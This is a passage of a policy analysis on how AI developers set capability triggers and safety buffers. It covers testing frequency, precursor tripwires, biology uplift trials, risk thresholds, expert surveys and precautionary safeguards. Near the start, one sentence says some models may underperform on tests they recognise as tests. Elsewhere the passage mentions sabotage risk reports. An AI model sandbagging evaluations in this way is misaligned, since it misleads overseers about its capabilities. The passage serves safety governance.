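The trigger therefore needs a separate allowance for these gains. If better tools could triple a model's tested time horizon, every trigger would have to be 1.6 doublings lower, so the 4-hour warning level would drop to 1.3 hours. A developer should add this allowance in full, as reactor engineers do with a bias, instead of combining it with random errors under the square root.

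Some models may also underperform on a test because they recognise it as a test, and better tools may not correct for that.

### Testing more often and planning for faster growth

Testing more often helps most when growth is fast. If capability doubles every two months and a developer takes a month to decide and stop, quarterly testing puts the hard trigger at 8 hours, before any margin. Monthly testing raises it to 16 hours, so the developer can continue for two more months before stopping.

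METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure one model's time horizon, so monthly testing would occupy a team for between a quarter and half of its time. The roughly 1,000 attempts should take about a day, but systems break, tasks need repair and several people have to check suspected cheating. Rushed testing can also leave results incomplete. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a result at only one setting for reasoning effort because the testing window was short, yet Astra's score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on this setting.

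Testing more often also does little to narrow an interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, because much of the error comes from which tasks are in the set and remains when the developer reuses the same tasks.

A developer can allow for uncertain growth by planning for the fast end of the estimated range. For models since 2023, METR's central estimate of the doubling time is 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161. Using 107 days instead of 131 lowers the warning level from 4.6 hours to 3.0. If the central estimate is right, the safeguards will be ready less than three months early.

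It is harder to decide whether to plan for 89 days, which is outside that interval. Assume, as in the earlier cost example, that each month of earliness costs $5 million and each month of lateness $100 million:

| The developer plans for | Actual doubling time | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 131 days | 5.7 months early | About $28 million |
| 131 days | 89 days | 3.8 months late | About $385 million |

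If these are the only two possibilities, planning for 89 days is the better choice as long as the developer sees more than about a 7 per cent chance that 89 days is right. If being early did much more harm, such as by delaying a product, the better choice could be different.

Capability can grow faster than even the fast end of an interval. AISI's narrow range in February was based on past models, and the next two models exceeded the trend, so a developer still has to update its triggers as new results come in.

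### Earlier warnings and harder tests

Some warnings don't depend on a growth estimate. In *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), Apollo Research, which studies deception and loss of control in AI, proposes watching for the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. The paper orders these skills from basic ones to those closest to an unacceptable risk, and each can act as a tripwire. Apollo Research wants developers to tell government testing bodies about any new precursor skill as soon as they find it, before they deploy the model.

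AISI's simulated attacks work in a similar way. One has 32 steps, and AISI records how many a model completes. If a model completes 20, AISI gets a warning that a pass-or-fail result would miss.

A tripwire for a necessary skill may go off long before the dangerous capability appears, or in models that never develop it. Fluent programming is necessary for many cyberattacks, but a tripwire for it would have gone off years ago. Tripwires for skills closer to the dangerous capability cause fewer false alarms but leave less time to implement safeguards. Apollo Research's scheme puts the skills in order but doesn't include the number of months between them, so a developer can't use it alone to size a buffer. The developer would also have to record when successive models gained each skill and estimate the gaps from that.

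Too many false alarms can also make people ignore a real one. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) warns that an overly strict test can restrict useful models and lose people's trust by the time a risk emerges. It recommends agreeing on thresholds while designing the test, and making them clear enough that experts won't argue about whether a model has passed.

A developer can reduce the damage from false alarms by using cheap tests for the early-warning level and expensive ones for the hard trigger. Karnofsky suggests basing the cheap tests on his limit evals, the hardest practical tests. Each cheap test should check for an ability a model needs to pass the limit eval, so the developer can run the limit eval only on models that pass the cheap test.

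Limit evals need experts, time and willing partners. For cyber operations, Karnofsky would give a model to people with the skills of a moderately resourced state's cyber staff. They would attempt attacks as difficult as those of the leading agencies, against consenting organisations. For persuasion, specialists would use a model to try to change votes more cheaply than television advertising or canvassing, and researchers would measure the effect on volunteers. One precedent is the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory asked new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

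Such a test may take so long that the developer has to start it near the early-warning level. Suppose a limit eval takes six months, cheap tests run every three months and a decision takes one month. If capability doubles every four months, the developer has to start the limit eval when the cheap tests show a time horizon of about 5.7 hours, or earlier to leave a margin. That is close to the 4-hour warning level, so the developer might as well start both the limit eval and the safeguards at 4 hours.

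By the time the results arrive, the developer's best model will have almost three times the time horizon of the model it tested. A reassuring result may therefore apply only to the older model. The developer can save time by preparing the laboratory and recruiting participants before the warning, though it will sometimes prepare for a test it doesn't need.

The developer also needs a rule for when the cheap tests reach the hard trigger before a limit eval is finished. The safe rule is to treat the trigger as crossed until the result is in. Some of those stops will be false alarms, and they will be the most expensive kind, because the developer will have to hold back a model while waiting for the result.

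## Triggers when the link from capability to harm is unknown

Even with perfect tests, a developer would still have to decide which level of capability is the limit. The worked example simply assumed a time horizon of 32 hours. To justify a real limit, a developer has to connect a test score to the harm it wants to prevent, through several steps:

```
test score → help for a real user → attempted attacks → successful attacks → harm
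```

Most of the evidence concerns the first link, and most of that is about biological weapons.

### From a test score to practical help

Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much better people do with a model than with other tools, such as a search engine.

Uplift can be large for work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments spent up to 13 hours on biosecurity-relevant tasks. Those with access to several models did substantially better than those with only the internet, and beat experts on several benchmarks. But the models often scored even higher alone, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give.

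Attack-planning tests are closer to the real threat. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked people with limited scientific training to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some used a search engine, some used a model, and some planned without the model and revised their plans with it the next day. Experts scored each plan without knowing which group had written it, and estimated the probability that it would cause mass casualties.

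Across the four areas, some plans written with the model contained expert-level instructions. But the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A developer that set its limit at "gives expert-level instructions" would have treated the model as over the limit in areas where the study did not confirm material uplift.

Planning also leaves out the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks, in order, were to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. Half the novices had only the internet, and the others also had the leading models of mid-2025, with misuse classifiers switched off.

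| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The result in the first row is too uncertain to show whether models help. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with models and 18.8 per cent without, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 350 people in each group for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

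After the trial, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the procedures, completing 21 of the 22 steps at higher rates. The models therefore probably helped a little, and an average improvement of more than 2.6 times is unlikely.

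That upper bound applies only to those models and users. The participants had four hours of training in using models, and 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The results were also published almost eight months after the trial started. At the growth rate in the worked example, time horizons would have risen almost fourfold in that time.

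How quickly the bound goes out of date depends on why the novices failed. They may have lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. If it is right, improvements in written advice may not help novices much.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans in November 2026, found another cause. Their analysis of the participants' conversations, done for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, showed that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, adds that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If these papers are right, repeating the trial with current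 models could show much more uplift.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a planning-only trial with newer models. Reflection, an AI developer, compared novices using its own model with novices using a rival model, Kimi K3. The trial included a significant outlier and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial was too small and inconclusive to rule that out. The company is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

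### From practical help to harm

A trial with novices also can't establish how much a model would help other attackers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes four kinds:

- **Lone attackers** gain information and help with problems, but still lack skill and equipment.
- **Organised groups** can pool their skills and make more use of the same information.
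- **Insiders** can get around a developer's or laboratory's access checks.
- **States** may gain less in relative terms, but a small improvement could matter more because they have specialists and advanced facilities.

The number of attacks depends on how many of the people able to carry one out want to try, and the damage depends partly on how well society has prepared. Developers know what their models can do, while governments hold most of the intelligence about possible attackers. There have also been few incidents to learn from.

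A simple calculation shows how these uncertainties combine:

```
added harm per year = attempts × chance of success without a model
                      × (uplift − 1) × damage
```

Suppose ten people a year make a serious attempt, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without a model, and a success causes $100 billion of damage. If the trial's uplift of 1.42 applied to the whole attack, models would add $42 million of expected harm a year. With an uplift of 2.62, they would add $162 million. But all the inputs except the uplift are invented. If the number of attempts and the chance of success could each be ten times higher or lower, the $42 million could be anything from $420,000 to $4.2 billion. A larger laboratory trial would not narrow that range, because it would measure only the uplift.

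The formula also treats the number of attempts as fixed. More people might try if they thought a model would help them succeed.

The more steeply risk rises with capability, the less an error in the risk estimate shifts the trigger. Suppose risk doubles whenever the time horizon doubles. A developer whose risk estimate was ten times too low would set the limit 3.3 doublings too high. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that is 13 months of growth, which is longer than the whole buffer for the warning level, excluding its margin. If risk instead rose eightfold with each doubling, the same error would shift the limit by only about four months. A limit is therefore easier to set for a capability that suddenly makes an attack feasible than for one that gradually makes attacks easier. The biology trials don't measure how steeply risk rises, because they compare people with and without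 models at a single point in time.

### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, recommends that a developer first define how much risk is acceptable, such as a maximum increase in the yearly probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people. The developer should then model the ways a capability could lead to that harm, and set the limit at the capability level where the estimated risk would exceed the threshold.

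A developer that sets its biological and cyber limits separately may accept much more risk in one area than in the other. It can compare the two risks by measuring both in expected deaths or economic damage. Estimating likelihood also helps prevent limits that are too strict. Koessler and her colleagues found that developers mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, without asking how probable that harm was.

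For now, the three researchers would use risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds, alongside expert judgement and ordinary principles of safe design. They don't recommend letting risk estimates decide by themselves, because rare catastrophes are hard to estimate in any industry and researchers understand little about why AI systems fail. A developer may also be tempted to produce low estimates, since a high one could stop a release. One remedy is to ask separate assessors about each step of an attack, so that nobody can easily adjust the total.

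Choosing an acceptable level of risk is also difficult. Across the industries and countries reviewed, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. If risk doubled with each doubling of the time horizon, the limits set by the two ends of that range would be more than 16 doublings apart, or about five and a half years of growth.

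Developers also have to choose a baseline for measuring a model's risk. If a company counts only the risk its model adds beyond that of its rivals' existing models, it can justify a dangerous release by pointing to theirs. If the baseline also includes models it expects rivals to release, every company can justify a reckless release by predicting that others will be reckless too.

### Where experts disagree

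Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, put 98 statements to 166 experts in the autumn of 2024. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the experts gave these average answers about what capability thresholds should be based on:

| Basis | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Models of how a capability could lead to harm | 1.05 |
| Studies of uplift in people | 0.61 |
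| Risk thresholds | 0.54 |

Respondents from companies averaged −0.08 on risk thresholds, while everyone else averaged 0.70. Company respondents were also less worried that weak capability tests make thresholds hard to set. They may see less need for a risk estimate because they have more confidence in the tests, or they may prefer thresholds that their employers can control. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, and only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector.

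On average, the experts were exactly neutral about a strict rule against deployment above a risk threshold. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to unreliable risk estimates. The experts supported outside checks much more, and the statement they agreed with most (1.56) was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds.

A threshold that outsiders can verify has to be precise, and precision may make it a worse guide to danger. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers about red lines for AI that automates its own development. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better than a benchmark score does, but people can keep arguing about whether a model has achieved it. A benchmark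 score is easy to check, but a model might reach it without being able to do research. Anthropic stopped requiring stronger safeguards at its original autonomy threshold for a similar reason.

The interviewees also disagreed about timing. A red line set too early could block useful work, and one set too late would be useless. Five clearly preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Only 25 of the 182 researchers that Field and colleagues invited took part, so these views may not be typical.

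A precise test that tracks the danger loosely can still serve as an early warning, where a false alarm only starts preparations, but it is harder to defend as a hard trigger. A vague hard trigger is also risky, because a developer can always decide that its model hasn't crossed it. A precise hard trigger with a narrow, temporary exception, like the one in American bank law, at least requires the developer to explain why it wants to continue.

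### Adapting bank buffers to AI

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes replacing a direct measure of risk with scores modelled on the Basel capital rules. They would apply to models that developers use internally, and a worse score would bring stricter controls. There are three:

- **Effective Compute-at-Risk** multiplies a model's effective training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for its autonomy and one for how many people and systems it can affect.
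- **Cumulative Red-Team Hours** counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model. Hours count for less if the testers lack independence or have limited access.
- **The Alignment Robustness Score** runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

Mehta's example is a research agent with 3 × 10²⁶ operations of effective training compute. Its autonomy factor is probably 0.70 but could be 0.85, and its reach factor is probably 0.15 but could be 0.25:

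```
central estimate:   3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 ≈ 3.2 × 10^25
cautious estimate:  3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10^25
```

The strictest tier in the example starts at 5 × 10²⁵. Mehta uses the cautious estimate, so the model falls in that tier. Its developer would have to restrict the agent's network access, stop giving it to new users and arrange an independent evaluation. Using the cautious estimate rewards openness, since the autonomy range is wide only because the developer disclosed too little about the agent's tools.

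All these thresholds are illustrative. Mehta anticipates the objection that the metrics are "estimates layered on estimates" and could give false assurance, since they look as rigorous as bank ratios but lack the conditions that make those ratios work. For example, there are no accounts to audit and no market price that falls when a developer becomes riskier. He replies that he borrows the function of Basel's rules, not their form, and that pilot exercises would calibrate the metrics or prove them wrong.

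The reply justifies running a pilot but not relying on the scores yet. The proposed exercises would simulate incidents, such as an insider trying to steal a developer's internal agent, and measure how quickly people respond and how well they share information. They wouldn't show whether a score of 5 × 10²⁵ is dangerous. The Basel Committee, by contrast, could at least check its thresholds against past banking crises.

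Another weakness of the autonomy factor is that it compares each model with the most autonomous system so far. If a new system appears and the old leader now rates only 0.7, the research agent's cautious autonomy factor falls from 0.85 to about 0.6, and its score falls to 4.5 × 10²⁵. The agent then leaves the strictest tier even though it hasn't changed. A regulator could lower the tier boundary to compensate, but would then need another way to decide where the danger begins.

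The metrics also leave out how long safeguards take to build. Mehta proposes an index of how fast capability is rising across the industry, which would tighten requirements during surges. The index supplies the growth term in the sizing calculation, but a developer would still need the safeguards' lead time to know when to start work.

### Acting when a capability cannot be ruled out

A developer without a reliable risk estimate can treat a model as dangerous until good evidence shows otherwise. OpenAI did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use software on a user's behalf. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for its High level as a precaution.

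Anthropic took a similar approach to a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would reach if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it found it hard to rule out that a model had reached the threshold. It decided to write a sabotage risk report for each frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, as the threshold would have required, instead of arguing each time about whether the model had crossed it. It published such a report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

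This approach assumes that the safeguards are ready or quick to finish. If they aren't, a developer that can't rule out a capability has to stop. The precaution was practical for OpenAI because it had been preparing its biological safeguards, and for Anthropic because a report is much less disruptive than a pause. When the required response is very disruptive, a developer has a strong reason to decide that it can rule the capability out.

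The developer also has to specify how much help it is ruling out. The biology trial's upper bound of 2.62 is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't make novices five times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. If a policy requires a developer to rule out "significant" help without giving a figure, the developer can interpret the same result either way.

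The main drawback is false alarms, which become more frequent as tests become less informative. Koessler and her colleagues' objection to ignoring likelihood applies here too, because a developer may restrict a useful model over a harm that is possible but very unlikely. A false alarm is easier to accept when it leads to a classifier that blocks a few harmless requests than when it leads to a ban on release.

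### Ordered tiers without probabilities

Developers can also rank capabilities from less to more dangerous and require stronger safeguards at each higher tier, as OpenAI does with High and Critical. They have to get the order right and know which safeguards are good enough for each tier, but they don't have to say how probable an attack is at any tier.

Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues mostly supported having several tiers of capability threshold, with an average agreement of 0.90. But they also agreed, at an average of 1.13, that it is unclear which safeguards would be adequate for which capabilities, so the second assumption is much weaker than the first.

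Tiers are easy to write but, like Apollo Research's ordered skills, they don't show how far apart they are, so a developer still needs to forecast when models will reach them to decide when to start on safeguards. Tiers in different areas may also represent very different amounts of risk, an inconsistency that risk thresholds are meant to fix.

A single order of capability tiers may not suit every attacker. A model that gives basic laboratory advice might help novices but add nothing for a state, and novices might have no use for a model that helps specialists design experiments. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring uplift separately for each group. A developer could then set separate tiers for each group, but would have to run many more tests.

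### Preparing before any trigger

If a developer doesn't know where the limit is, it may be better to start building safeguards immediately than to look for the right warning level. Suppose it thinks its models could reach the limit at any time in the next three years, with every date equally likely. Deciding and building take nine months. As in the earlier cost example, each month of lateness costs $100 million and each month of earliness $5 million:

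| Start work | Expected lateness | Expected earliness | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.1 months | 10.1 months | About $163 million |
| In a year | 6.1 months | 3.1 months | About $628 million |

The developer has to guess how much harm being late would do, but the guess can be rough. Starting now is best as long as each month of being late is at least three times as bad as each month of being early. If they are equally bad, the developer should wait nine months.

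This assumes that the developer knows which safeguards to build. The assumption is reasonable for weight security, which protects against many kinds of misuse, but less reasonable for defences against a capability nobody has seen. Koessler and her colleagues value risk thresholds partly because such thresholds avoid committing developers to safeguards too soon. A company can also find it hard to sustain early preparation, as Anthropic found after ASL-3. Publishing a completion date for each safeguard would create some of the pressure that a trigger otherwise provides.

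### Limiting the pace to the lead time

The sizing rule can also give the fastest growth that a known buffer allows. A developer that doesn't know the limit can't use the rule this way, but it can slow down so that its safeguards keep up.

Suppose the developer is confident that its models can double their time horizon once more without reaching the limit. If a full response takes twelve months, the developer could allow only one doubling in that time instead of three, and finish the safeguards for the next doubling before allowing it. Each time, it would only need to judge that the limit is more than one doubling away, without knowing exactly where the limit is.

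That judgement can still be wrong, and a developer can't always control the size of a step, as the sudden rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. Smaller training runs with tests between them would reduce this risk but not remove it.

Of these approaches, slowing down would put a developer that acts alone at the greatest disadvantage. After a year, rivals that kept to the old rate would have models with four times the time horizon of the developer's own. Karnofsky objects to promising a unilateral pause for this reason, and the same argument applies to a unilateral speed limit. Amodei's proposed legal limits would also bind competitors, but only where the law applies. Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed would probably still object, because they think a fixed restriction could delay beneficial work over a danger that turns out to be minor.

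A slower pace would also give researchers time to study one generation of models before the next arrives. A trial like the one by Hong and colleagues takes almost eight months from start to publication, so one doubling every eight months, half the growth rate in the worked example, would let the results apply to models close to the best available. A developer would learn much less by waiting for attacks. If a model created a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, the developer would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing none in the first year, so it would have to look for blocked attempts and near misses instead.
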